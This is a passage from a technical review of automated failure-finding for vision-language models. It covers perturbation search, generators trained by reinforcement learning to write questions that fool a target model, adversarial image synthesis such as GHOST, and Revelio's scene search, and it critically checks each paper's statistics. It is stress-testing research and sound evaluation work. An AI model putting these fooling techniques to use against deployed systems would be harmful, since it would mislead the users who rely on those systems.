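Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is similar on single objects. Even under the loosest criterion, image-only search made it fail on 20.8% of seeds, compared with 100% for text-only search and 84.4% for joint search. On single objects, by contrast, image-only search made InternVL3.5-8B fail on 78.1% of seeds, and no setting was significantly better than another for InternVL3.5 or Kimi-VL. InternVL3.5's language model comes from the Qwen3 series, so the choice of language model can't fully explain Qwen3-VL's weakness to text.

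The main argument for combining perturbations is that joint search needed smaller text edits than text-only search. Weissl and colleagues measured edit size as the number of character changes relative to prompt length. Joint search produced significantly smaller edits in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and scene. For Qwen3-VL on single objects, the average edit size was 0.22 with joint search and 0.35 with text-only search, with no loss of image quality compared with image-only search.

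This would matter in practice because two mild problems together are probably more common than one severe one. For example, a driver might have a slightly foggy camera and a speech recogniser that gets one word wrong.

But the shared budget alone produces some of this result. A random first candidate in the joint setting splits its budget between image and text, so its text edits tend to be about half as strong as in a text-only search. MoST also stops at the first candidate that is good enough instead of looking for the smallest edit that works. For InternVL3.5 on single objects, the joint tests used an average budget of 0.23 for the image and 0.23 for the text, close to the 0.25 each that an even split of a random budget would give. A better comparison would limit text-only search to the small text budgets that joint search used and check whether text-only search then fails more often.

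Weissl and colleagues also combine damage and subtlety in one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{before}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{IoU}_{\text{before}}} \times (1 - \bar{a})$$

$\bar{a}$ is the size of the change, from 0 to 1, averaged over the modalities that were altered. (The published version also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) Joint search scored significantly higher than text-only search in six of the 16 combinations and never significantly lower. But averaging over the modalities favors joint search. A text edit of size 0.3 on its own multiplies the score by 0.7. Adding an almost invisible image change raises that factor to about 0.85, even if the image change contributed nothing to the failure.

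### Few driving scenes and many format errors

The results for driving scenes come from few pictures. Depending on the model, 64% to 89% of the unaltered driving pictures failed the entry requirement. The published rates imply only 10 usable seed pictures for Qwen3-VL, 20 for Kimi-VL, 6 for InternVL3.5 and 15 for Nemotron. The rates also fit a total of 56 pictures rather than the stated 100.

With six seeds, no difference between settings could have been statistically significant. Even if all six failed in one setting and none in the other, McNemar's test would give a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^6 = 0.031$. Correcting for the three pairs of settings raises that to 0.094, above the usual threshold of 0.05. On InternVL3.5's driving scenes, text-only search's lead over joint search, 100% against 67%, is a difference of two pictures.

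The failure criterion matters just as much. For Kimi-VL on driving scenes, joint search caused misplaced boxes in 10% of cases, but the failure rate rises to 100% when malformed output (JSON that a program couldn't read) counts too. On pictures with several kinds of object, it rises from 16% to 92%. A missing bracket would break software that depends on the model, but it doesn't show that the model failed to locate the car. Weissl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the categories separately.

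Empty answers are also ambiguous because altering the text can make the prompt unclear. If the prompt asks for an "ella font", returning nothing may be reasonable. When the search changed only the text, Qwen3-VL ended up returning no boxes for about half of its single-object seeds. People who looked at a sample of the altered inputs judged 60% to 76% of them clear enough to attempt, depending on the model.

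### Long searches and random draws

Qwen3-VL resisted image corruption despite its weakness to text. Its image-only runs on single objects tried an average of 4,489 candidates, close to the maximum of 5,050, and nearly all ended with the boxes still roughly in place. This is much stronger evidence of robustness to these twelve corruptions than a test at three fixed levels would be. It is not evidence of robustness to pixel attacks or to corruptions outside the list, such as the enlargement that did the most damage in the tests by Saxena and colleagues.

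The number of candidates also suggests that the 4.2% failure rate is too low. By MoST's own rule, a run stops early only after finding a candidate that meets all three limits. Every run tries at least 50 candidates, so an average of 4,489 means that at least

$$\frac{5{,}050 - 4{,}489}{5{,}000} \approx 11\%$$

of the runs stopped early. For pictures with several objects of the same kind, the same calculation gives at least 41%, although only about 10% of those runs counted as misplaced boxes. Weissl and colleagues return a "Pareto-optimal" candidate from each run, meaning one that no other candidate beats. It may often not be the candidate that triggered the stop. If so, the search found more failures than the results show, and Qwen3-VL is less robust to image corruption than it appears.

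Weissl and colleagues compare their three settings only with each other. They don't report how many failures a fixed suite or 5,050 random combinations would find on the same seeds, so their results can't show that the evolutionary search was necessary.

In some cases, random sampling found failures before evolution had contributed much, if anything. The first 50 candidates of each run are random, and Nemotron's text-only runs on pictures with several kinds of object all stopped after exactly 50. Kimi-VL's image-only runs on driving scenes took an average of 58. Qwen3-VL's joint runs on pictures with several kinds of object took 458 candidates on average, so selection may have helped there, but 458 random candidates might have done equally well.

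Other studies do compare their search with random generation. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary search to arrange computer-generated car interiors. In its best comparison, it reports failure rates up to ten times higher than with random generation. However, this search changes the contents of the scene rather than corrupting a finished picture.

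In a study of lighting, random changes caused most of the drop in a robot's success rate. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, aimed a spotlight at a simulated robot's workspace and searched over its colour, brightness, height and beam width. The robot model, SmolVLA, succeeded in 81.2% of one set of tasks under normal light, 15.4% under randomly chosen spotlights and 0% under the spotlight that the search found. Even this comparison favours the search, because it compares the average random light with the worst light from many trials. The worst of an equal number of random lights might also have reduced success to nearly zero.

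Watanabe and colleagues then trained a second version of the model on pictures with randomly altered colours, and the search barely lowered its success rate, from 79.4% under normal light to 78.8% under the optimised spotlight. But the model had become robust largely by ignoring colour, and in simulation it still succeeded in up to 90.5% of attempts when the pictures were grey. When a real robot had to pick up either a red ball or a blue one on command, models trained this way succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials under ordinary light, about the rate expected from choosing a ball at random. SmolVLA without the extra training succeeded in 78.8%. When the researchers varied brightness and saturation but not hue during training, success rose to 95.0% under ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

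## How do question generators learn to find failures?

MoST can blur a photograph and misspell a prompt, but the task stays the same. Asking a model to count three butterflies in a blurred photograph doesn't show whether it can count the twelve chairs behind them. A *question generator* is a model that writes new questions for the target model. It can leave the photograph unchanged and search over possible questions about it.

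A new question has no earlier answer to compare with, but a wrong answer is still a failure, whether or not the model was ever right about that picture. Consistent errors therefore count as failures, although they cancel out of a robustness drop because the model makes them both before and after the input changes.

### Early versions of the idea

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that relies on people to judge a model's outputs. A user types a topic such as "stop sign", and the tool retrieves matching photographs from a collection of five billion. The user marks some of the model's outputs as right or wrong, and the tool then retrieves photographs that resemble both the topic and the earlier failures. The aim is to find *failure modes*, which are conditions a person can describe under which the model often fails. For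 example, users discovered that Google's object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

In a study of forty people, participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a version that searched by topic alone. The simpler version also lacked AdaVision's suggestions for new topics and its automatic labels, so the feedback from earlier failures may not explain the whole difference. But AdaVision still found more failures in a separate comparison over 12 topics, where only the retrieval method differed.

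Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, automated the step from individual failures to failure modes. Their system, MultiMon, finds pairs of sentences that CLIP's text encoder represents almost identically but a second text encoder does not, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". GPT-4 then describes what 150 of these pairs have in common. This produced 14 failure modes, including negation and quantifiers. Without the pairs, language models named only two of the 14, so GPT-4 was drawing on the pairs and not only on weaknesses that were already known. However, these are failures of an encoder, and Tong and colleagues tested them on systems that generate images, not on VLMs that answer questions.

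*ConMe* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used the target models' answers to guide the questions. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, and four smaller open models each described a photograph. GPT-4V used all the descriptions to write two-option questions about details the smaller models had missed. Given their answers, it then wrote a harder set. LLaVA-1.5 scored 57.7% on the finished set, compared with 88.5% on the older benchmark that supplied the photographs.

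Some of that drop comes from a filter. Huang and colleagues discarded every question that all four small models answered correctly. Suppose each of the four would get 80% of the unfiltered questions right, with independent errors. On the questions that survive the filter, each would score only

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.8^4}{1 - 0.8^4} \approx 66\%$$

The four models lost 29 to 33 points. Two open models that played no part in the process lost 12 and 15 points, which is a better guide to how hard the questions are. GPT-4V scored only 80.1% on questions it had written. It scored about the same (81.8%) on a manually verified subset, so wrong answer keys explain little of its loss.

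GPT-4V adapted its questions to the answers it received, but it was not trained on the results, so it could not reuse what worked on one photograph when it moved to the next. Training the question generator lets it retain what worked.

### FuzzingRL

In FuzzingRL, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write questions that a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gets wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

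Each question starts from a photograph, an ability to test and a *role*, which is a way of making the question difficult. Xu and colleagues count 24 abilities, such as recognising colours, counting and reading text (their published list has 23). Two of the eight roles, lightly altering the picture and paraphrasing the question, resemble the entries of a fixed test suite. The other six are adding negation or similar logic, including an assumption that the picture doesn't support, combining several conditions, asking about unexpected sights (such as a hand with six fingers), asking about depth, and asking what would follow from an imagined change.

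After training on example questions, the generator uses different roles to write several candidate questions that test the same ability on the same photograph. The target model answers them all. A candidate scores 1 if the model's answer is wrong, 0 if it is right, and −1 if the photograph doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o assigns the scores, and people take over when its judgment is uncertain.

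Suppose the generator has to test counting with a photograph of six chairs. "How many chairs are there?" scores 0 because the target answers it correctly. "How many chairs would there be if two more were added?" scores 1 because the target gets it wrong. "How many chairs are in the next room?" scores −1 because the photograph doesn't show the next room. The highest- and lowest-scoring questions form a *preference pair*, with the question about adding two chairs as the winner $q^+$ and the question about the next room as the loser $q^-$. If the target had answered the first two questions correctly, the pair would match a question that scored 0 with the one that scored −1, and the generator would still learn to ask about things the picture shows.

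The generator then learns from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\pi(q)$ be the probability that the current generator writes question $q$, and $\pi_0(q)$ the probability before this stage of training. Leaving out an extra term that also keeps the generator close to its starting point, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(q^+)}{\pi_0(q^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(q^-)}{\pi_0(q^-)}\right]\right)$$

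Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a difference counts. The loss falls when the winning question's probability rises relative to the losing one's. Once a pair is well separated, separating it further barely lowers the loss, so the generator learns mostly from the pairs it still gets wrong.

After four rounds, the target's accuracy on the generated questions fell from 86.58% to 65.53%. Both questions in a pair concern the same photograph and the same ability, so the generator learns which roles and wordings cause mistakes, not which abilities are weak. It also writes one question for each photograph and ability in the evaluation, so the drop can't come simply from asking more counting questions.

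Some of the effect occurs without training. When the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the questions, giving it the eight roles lowered the target's accuracy from 93.29% to 85.33%.

### Which model had a 34.47% error rate?

In their main comparison, Xu and colleagues report a *fooling rate* of 34.47% for FuzzingRL's questions and 7.59% for GPT-4o's. The fooling rate is the share of answerable questions that the test model gets wrong. They name GPT-4o as the test model for this comparison, but elsewhere they report that it answers 83.86% of FuzzingRL's questions correctly, an error rate of about 16%. The 34.47% figure exactly matches the final error rate of Qwen2.5-VL-32B (100 − 65.53), the model the generator trained against.

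For questions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the same comparison lists fooling rates of 6.71% without the roles and 14.67% with them. These also match the error rates implied by the accuracies of 93.29% and 85.33% that Xu and colleagues attribute to Qwen2.5-VL-32B. So the whole comparison probably used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and the mention of GPT-4o is probably a mistake.

If all the generators were tested on the model FuzzingRL trained against, its 34.47% is a real result, but only FuzzingRL had the advantage of training on that model. If the other generators were tested on GPT-4o, the fair figure to compare is FuzzingRL's 16%, which is only slightly above the 14.67% that an untrained model achieved using the roles alone.

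### Other models and recurring mistakes

Xu and colleagues also gave the trained generator's questions to models it had not trained against. Accuracy ranged from 67.45% for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B to GPT-4o's 83.86%. Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer relative of the target, scored 73.78%. These scores come without the same models' scores on questions from an untrained generator, so they don't show how much the training contributed. (People scored 100%, which may be true by definition, since people also decided which answers were correct.)

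Tracking the fooling rate through training gives better evidence. On the target model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the rate kept rising, while on three other models it rose until about round four and then levelled off or fell. The generator apparently learned about weaknesses that many VLMs share in the early rounds, and about weaknesses peculiar to the target in the later ones. Xu and colleagues therefore stopped at round four, but a developer who only wants to test one model would have reason to continue.

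They describe four patterns in the failures:

- Counting is generally reliable for small numbers, but accuracy drops sharply above five.
- On some yes/no questions, models say "yes" too often.
- Changing the reference point can change the answer, as when "Which one is closer to you?" becomes "Which one is closer to the camera?"
- Added conditions cause mistakes even when the arithmetic is easy, for example when a question asks how many cars there would be if 20 more were added.

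Xu and colleagues give no failure rates for these patterns, so the patterns are leads for further testing, not measurements. The counting pattern is the easiest to check, by plotting accuracy against the number of objects in each photograph. Questions that add cars to those in the picture test both counting and addition, because a model that miscounts the cars will also get the sum wrong. To test addition separately, a tester can also ask for the plain count and score the sum only on photographs where that count was right.

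### Paying for variety

FuzzingRL covers many abilities because Xu and colleagues specify which ones the questions should test. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the subject of each question to the generator and reward it for producing varied questions.

Their system has three models. The *questioner* sees a photograph and writes questions, normally two. The *answerer* is the target model, which stays unchanged. The *verifier*, a larger reasoning model, decides whether each question is valid and whether the answer is correct. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B played both questioner and answerer on 1,000 COCO photographs. The reward for a question is

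$$R = \lambda_1\,(\delta_{\text{sem}} + \delta_{\text{lex}})\,V\,(1 - C) \;-\; \lambda_2\,(1 - V)$$

$V$ is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise. A valid question is grammatical, stands alone, depends on the picture and has an unambiguous answer. $C$ is 1 if the answerer is right. The product $V(1-C)$ is therefore 1 only when the answerer gets a valid question wrong. The last term penalizes invalid questions, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the sizes of the reward and the penalty.

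The two remaining terms reward variety:

$$\delta_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \max_{q'} \cos(q, q') \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{lex}} = \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

The first compares the meaning of the new question with that of every earlier question $q'$ that the answerer got wrong on the same photograph. A near-copy of one of those questions earns almost no reward. In the second, $n$ is the number of earlier questions that the answerer got wrong, on any photograph, and that began with the same two words as the new one.

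Suppose both $\lambda$s are 1, and the answerer gets "How many chairs are behind the counter?" wrong. The closest earlier success on this photograph has a similarity of 0.4 to this question, and four earlier successes began with "How many". The reward is $0.6 + 1/5 = 0.8$. With 99 such successes instead of four, the reward would be 0.61. A valid question that the answerer gets right earns 0, and an invalid one earns −1. The bonus for an opening shrinks quickly as successes with that opening accumulate, so late in training it mostly rewards rare openings.

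The questioner learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It writes a group of outputs for the same photograph, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

Jain and colleagues compared this method with several other ways of writing questions. In *expert iteration*, the questioner trains for five rounds on its own successful questions, without a reward for variety. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no role in training, scored the results. It agreed with people on only 75% of judgements about whether an answer had failed. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is the product of the first two.

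| Method | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Valid and answered wrongly, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 83.7 | 32.2 | 27.0 |
| Trained on questions from existing benchmarks | 83.9 | 37.0 | 31.0 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4 | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| ConMe's prompting method | 76.6 | 39.9 | 30.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4 | 47.6 | 39.7 |
| Benchmark questions, then reinforcement learning | 86.7 | 50.7 | 44.0 |

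The middle column shows the *failure discovery rate*. Reinforcement learning reaches 47.58%, 7.7 points above ConMe (39.89%), the best method without it. However, ConMe's method produces more invalid questions. When all of the questioner's output is counted, reinforcement learning leads by 5.8 points and expert iteration is second.

### What only this method found

Jain and colleagues used language models to sort the questions by the skills they require. Only the questioners trained with reinforcement learning tested 11 of the skills, including recognising damage, comparing parts and working out what a connector is attached to. The answerer failed about half of the questions on these skills. Six other skills, such as detecting clouds, appeared only in questions from the other methods and had an average failure rate of about 28%.

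"Only" is too strong, because the count leaves out any skill with 20 or fewer questions. For example, recognising user interfaces is listed as a skill that reinforcement learning missed, but another set of results gives a 56.6% failure rate on that skill for what appears to be the same run. The questioner probably found failures on that skill but generated too few questions about it for the skill to be counted.

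The total number of skills is also unreliable. One version of the paper gives 131 skills for reinforcement learning and at most 94 for the methods without it. Another version, with identical failure rates, gives 126 and 109, which cuts reinforcement learning's lead from 37 skills to 17. The questions seem to be the same in both versions, so the difference must come from how the language models grouped them into skills.

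As training went on, the questions became longer and less direct. Early ones named an object, while later ones described it, for instance as a "surface sprinkled with granular elements". One generated question asks which traffic light is immediately left of the train and south-west of the stop sign above it. Jain and colleagues count this complexity as a strength, but they set out to find mistakes on simple visual concepts that people grasp without effort, and their definition of a valid question excludes compositional ones. A model that gets the traffic-light question wrong may have recognized everything in the picture but misinterpreted the question.

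### A higher failure rate with a simpler reward

Jain and colleagues also trained the questioner with parts of the reward removed. They kept the answerer and the photographs the same, and all three versions below kept the penalty for invalid questions. The variety score measures how evenly the questions are spread across different opening words.

| Terms for variety | Failure discovery rate | Variety of openings | Skills |
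|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.70% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Meaning only | 56.54% | 0.19 | 118 |
| Meaning and opening words | 47.58% | 0.53 | 126 |

Without the two terms, the questioner finds one weakness and keeps generating "How many…?" questions. Its failure discovery rate is 19 points higher (66.70% versus 47.58%), although the answerer is no worse. Both rates depend on the questioner and the reward as well as the answerer, so neither is the answerer's error rate on questions about photographs.

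This experiment also makes reinforcement learning look stronger than the main comparison does. Expert iteration, which scored 38.36%, has no reward for variety, and its questions, with a variety score of 0.19, are almost as repetitive as those from reinforcement learning without that reward. It is therefore fairer to compare expert iteration with that version, which scored 66.70%, than with the version in the main comparison, which scored 47.58%.

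The evidence that training broadens coverage is weaker. The reward and the variety score both count the first two words of a question, so the method wins on a measure it was directly trained to improve. When the reward counted three or four words instead, the questioner covered 109 and 108 skills respectively, no more than the untrained questioner's 109. Coverage also depended on the number of questions per photograph. It fell to 78 skills with one question instead of two, and rose to 137 with four, though the failure discovery rate then fell to 42.79%.

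### Stronger targets

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with two stronger answerers and a larger questioner, training a new questioner for each pairing. These are the failure discovery rates, in per cent:

| Answerer | 3B questioner, RL | 3B questioner, expert iteration | 7B questioner, RL | 7B questioner, expert iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.6 | 38.4 | 51.3 | 40.7 |
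| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.6 | 28.7 | 54.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4 | 23.7 | 39.0 | 26.8 |

A larger questioner finds more failures in every case. Against Qwen3-VL-8B, increasing the questioner from 3 to 7 billion parameters raises the failure rate by almost ten points, so a low failure rate can mean that the questioner was too weak. With both questioners, the lead over expert iteration widens from the first answerer to the second, then shrinks for Qwen3-VL-8B. This only partly supports the claim by Jain and colleagues that the lead widens as the answerer gets stronger.

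Some skills stayed hard for all three answerers. With the 3B questioner, their failure rates for recognising signs were 57.5%, 49.2% and 49.9%, while the failure rate for spotting fine differences fell from 58.2% to 12.2%. Each answerer faced different questions, so the rates are not directly comparable, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to the questions alone.

None of the three answerers has more than 8 billion parameters, and the commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are several generations old. Neither study measured how often a trained questioner would find failures in today's leading models.

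### Generating the picture as well

A question can only test what the photograph shows. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, built an auditor, AuditDM, that can also change the picture. The auditor, a fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, writes questions, captions from which an image generator draws a new picture, and commands for an image editor. It too learns through GRPO. The reward is 1 if the target's answer differs in meaning from the answer of a group of other VLMs, and 0 if they agree.

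This reward can be computed without an expected answer, but it misses mistakes that the other models share with the target, because it can't distinguish them from correct answers. The auditor therefore doesn't learn to look for them. For example, if every VLM undercounts a crowd in the same way, the auditor gets no reward for asking how many people are in it.

AuditDM made PaliGemma2-3B fail in 91.1% of 20,000 attempts, compared with 21.4% for the same system without training. Training clearly helped, but 91.1% is probably too high. When Liu and colleagues manually checked 1,000 cases in which the target model disagreed with the other models, 81.3% were real failures. In the rest, both answers were acceptable or the picture didn't settle the question. If almost a fifth of the disagreements are false alarms, nine tenths of all attempts are unlikely to be real failures.

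The auditor also found small edits to irrelevant objects that changed the answer of the 28-billion-parameter PaliGemma2 but not that of the 3-billion version. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model isn't necessarily more robust. But they searched only for cases where the larger model failed and the smaller one did not. The opposite search would probably have found many cases where only the smaller model failed.

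The best evidence that the auditor finds failures that matter is that training on them improves a model's general performance. Gemma3-4B's score on MMBench, a general benchmark, rose from 67.6 to 75.0 after training on the auditor's questions and pictures, but only to 69.6 after training on the same original images with questions it had written itself. Training on isolated oddities shouldn't produce such a gain. But some of the gain may come from learning the other models' answers rather than from targeting weaknesses. In a separate experiment on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, new questions helped PaliGemma2-3B more than new or edited pictures did.

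Other methods keep the question fixed and search only for a picture that fools the model. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) starts with a photograph that lacks an object, such as a knife, and asks the model, "Do you see a knife in the image?" It adjusts the photograph's CLIP vector until the model is likely to say yes, while keeping the vector close to the original and away from the vector for "knife". An image generator then draws a picture from the adjusted vector, and an object detector throws out any picture that does contain a knife. One successful picture shows a banana whose stem looks like the edge of a blade.

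The method fooled three open models on 28% to 32% of the starting photographs. The pictures made to fool Qwen2.5-VL also fooled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time. People who looked at the pictures agreed that the object was absent in 89% of their responses, so the model may have been correct in a small share of the apparent successes.

Photographs like these may be rare outside the search. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) also generates misleading pictures, but then uses them to look for real photographs that resemble them and cause the same mistake. For 380 kinds of object, it found 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters of similar pictures in which a VLM reports something that isn't there. The failures therefore occur in real photographs, but DASH normally searches billions of web images. When Yazdan Parast and colleagues ran two versions of it on the 118,000 photographs of COCO, they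 found only 99 that fooled Qwen2.5-VL.

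## How are failure-prone scenes found?

*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents Revelio, a tool that searches for combinations of conditions under which the target model usually answers wrongly. The tester first lists the possible conditions, such as fog, a green light or an obstacle a few metres ahead. Every failure Revelio finds therefore already has a description, whereas a question generator produces thousands of wrong answers and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

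*Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024) had already used reinforcement learning to search combinations of named values, such as a person's gender and profession. Chaudhary and colleagues decided against that method because it needs too many model calls.

### Thirty conditions and a billion sets

In Revelio's driving tests, the model sees a simulated road from a car and reads that the car is moving at 15 mph and everything else is stationary. It must choose an emergency stop if something is in the lane within a few metres, slowing down if a hazard is further ahead, or continuing otherwise. The 30 conditions include six kinds of weather, two simulated towns, traffic lights, pedestrians, and obstacles that are "near" (2 to 4 metres) or "far" (15 to 25 metres). CARLA, a driving simulator, draws the scene and randomly varies the details the conditions don't specify.

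For a set of conditions $C$, let $f(C)$ be the probability that the model answers a random scene with those conditions wrongly:

$$f(C) = P\big(M(I,Q) \neq y(I,Q) \,\big|\, C\big), \qquad C \text{ is a failure mode if } f(C) \ge 0.6$$

Hand-written rules determine the expected answer, and when several apply, the most urgent one takes priority. For example, a container in the lane requires an emergency stop even if the light is green. In one such scene, Qwen3-VL's answer was to go because it wrongly located the container on the sidewalk.

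Each of the 30 conditions can be present or absent, which gives $2^{30}$ sets, or about a billion. Some are impossible, such as those that put a scene in both towns at once. Revelio's beam search builds sets of at most five conditions, but there are still about 174,000 of these before the impossible ones are excluded. The budget is 1,000 calls to the target model, and each set takes five calls, so a search can try only 200 sets. A set counts as a failure mode if the model gets at least three of its five scenes wrong.

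### Choosing which 200 to test

Beam search builds large sets out of small ones:

1. Test each condition on its own.
2. Keep the five most promising sets.
3. Extend each of them by one compatible condition, in every possible way, and test the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sets have five conditions or the budget runs out.

"Promising" means failing often without resembling the sets already kept. If $\Sigma$ is the group kept so far at this level, and $\tilde f(C)$ is the failure rate on five scenes, the score is

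$$\tilde f(C) - \lambda \max_{C' \in \Sigma} \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the search has already kept far debris with rain. The model fails on far debris with fog four times out of five, but that scene shares one of three conditions with the kept set, so it scores $0.8 - 0.33 = 0.47$. The search picks a cyclist in fog first, because the model fails on it three times out of five and it shares no conditions with the kept set, which gives it a score of 0.6.

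Under this procedure, the 30 single conditions and up to 145 pairs would make up most of the 200 sets. But the published failure modes include sets of five conditions, so the program probably tested fewer extensions than the description implies.

The other method, Gaussian-process Thompson sampling, spends the first 500 calls on beam search and then predicts which untested sets are likely to fail. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown value and the uncertainty of that estimate from the values of similar cases. This method measures the similarity of two sets by the number of conditions they share. Thompson sampling draws one random guess at all the failure rates that is consistent with the results so far, and uses it to choose the next set. The program tests five scenes with that set, updates the model, and repeats the process, for 100 rounds in all.

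The random draws keep the search from settling too early. Suppose the model estimates that fog adds 5 percentage points to the failure rate, give or take 20. In most draws fog looks fairly harmless, but in some it looks very harmful, and then the search tries it.

With this measure of similarity, the Gaussian process amounts to a linear regression, which gives each condition a score and adds up the scores. It can't represent two conditions that are harmful separately but harmless together, although Chaudhary and colleagues chose a Gaussian process partly to capture non-linear effects. They also tried a similarity measure that allows for such effects, but it found about half as many failure modes on driving (5.5% of sets against 10.5%) and the same number indoors. Adding up the scores may work better because the results to learn from are few and noisy.

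*FATE-VLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot-control models, using a model trained on earlier outcomes to pick scenes likely to cause a failure.

### Search against random sampling

Revelio's indoor tests use 33 conditions, such as a tipped glass, an open cabinet or a running child. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generates an image of a kitchen, and the tested model answers a two-option question about it, such as whether there is broken glass on the floor that could cut the child. The table shows the percentage of tested sets of conditions that counted as failure modes for five models available in spring 2026.

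| Model | Driving: random | Beam | Gaussian process | Indoor: random | Beam | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking) | 1.5 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0 | 48.0 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0 | 41.0 | 51.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

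For Gemini on driving, 3 of 200 random sets were failure modes, compared with 21 of 200 in the Gaussian-process run (half of which came from its opening beam search). That is seven times the random rate. For Haiku, which already got 45% of the random driving scenes wrong, the rate was only 1.6 times as high. Raising Gemini's thinking level from minimal to high cut the share of failure modes in the Gaussian-process runs from 18.5% to 9.0%.

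Many of these failure modes are variants of one weakness. Chaudhary and colleagues list five for Gemini from the Gaussian-process run on driving. One is far debris in "Town02", and the other four each add one condition to that pair: an intersection, a green light, near debris or clear weather. Town02 is one of the two CARLA maps on Revelio's list of conditions. It was among the five worst conditions for every model in a later analysis, but a developer can't learn from the name what on that map causes the mistakes.

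Random sampling is also a weak baseline. There are only 465 single conditions and pairs, so testing all of them five times would take 2,325 calls, a little over twice the budget. Some of the published failure modes are single conditions, such as far debris for Qwen3-VL, and simply testing each condition on its own would have found those.

Software testers use a shorter checklist called a covering array, in which every pair (or triple) of values appears in at least one test. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), testing combinations of two to four inputs can find more than 90% of software failures.

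Covering arrays did less well for VLMs in *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026). Wan and Wang combined 20 alterations of the picture with 20 of the question and ran all 400 combinations, so they could check any shorter list against the full results. They focused on questions that a model answered correctly under each alteration alone but failed under at least one combination. For two Qwen models, 25 tests from a covering array caught 53% to 57% of these questions. Testing the strongest combinations first caught 65% to 68%, and an order learned from other models' failures caught about 80%. None of these lists adapts to the target model, so a comparison with Revelio should include a list based on other models' failures as well as random sampling.

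### Three wrong answers out of five

A search reports the worst results out of 200, and some of those are just bad luck. Suppose a set has a true failure rate of 10%. The chance that the model still gets at least three of five scenes wrong is

$$\binom{5}{3}(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or about 0.9%. Two hundred such sets would yield one or two false failure modes.

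Sets are more likely to pass by chance when their true failure rate is closer to the threshold. With a true rate of 20%, 5.8% of sets pass, or about 12 in 200, and with a true rate of 40%, almost a third do. The test also misses real failure modes, since a set with a true rate of exactly 60% misses the threshold about a third of the time.

In Gemini's Gaussian-process run on driving, the average failure rate over all 1,000 calls was 22.8%. If every set had exactly that rate, about 16 of the 200 would have passed by luck. The actual count of 21 is therefore not enough to show that the search found any real failure modes without tests on new scenes.

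Testing each set on more scenes during the search would make it less likely that a set passes by luck. With ten scenes and a requirement of six wrong answers, a set with a true error rate of 10% passes only about once in 7,000 tries. When Chaudhary and colleagues tried ten scenes per set with Gemini, the share of failure modes in the Gaussian-process run on driving fell from 10.5% to 4.5%. Indoors, beam search's share fell from 24.7% to zero. (Their main results give 13.2% instead of 24.7% for what should be the same run.) But the budget stayed at 1,000 calls, so the search covered only 100 sets and may have stopped before it reached the failing combinations. The shares could therefore have fallen because fewer sets passed by luck, because the search was too short, or both.

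### Twenty fresh scenes

Chaudhary and colleagues also retested the ten sets with the highest failure rates for each model and method, on 20 new scenes each. The new scenes played no part in choosing the sets, so their failure rates don't have the same upward bias. The table gives the average failure rate over the ten sets, in per cent.

| Model | Driving: random | Beam | Gaussian process | Indoor: random | Beam | Gaussian process |
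|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (medium thinking) | 48.5 | 78.0 | 96.0 | 18.5 | 51.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 74.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.5 | 49.0 | 59.0 |
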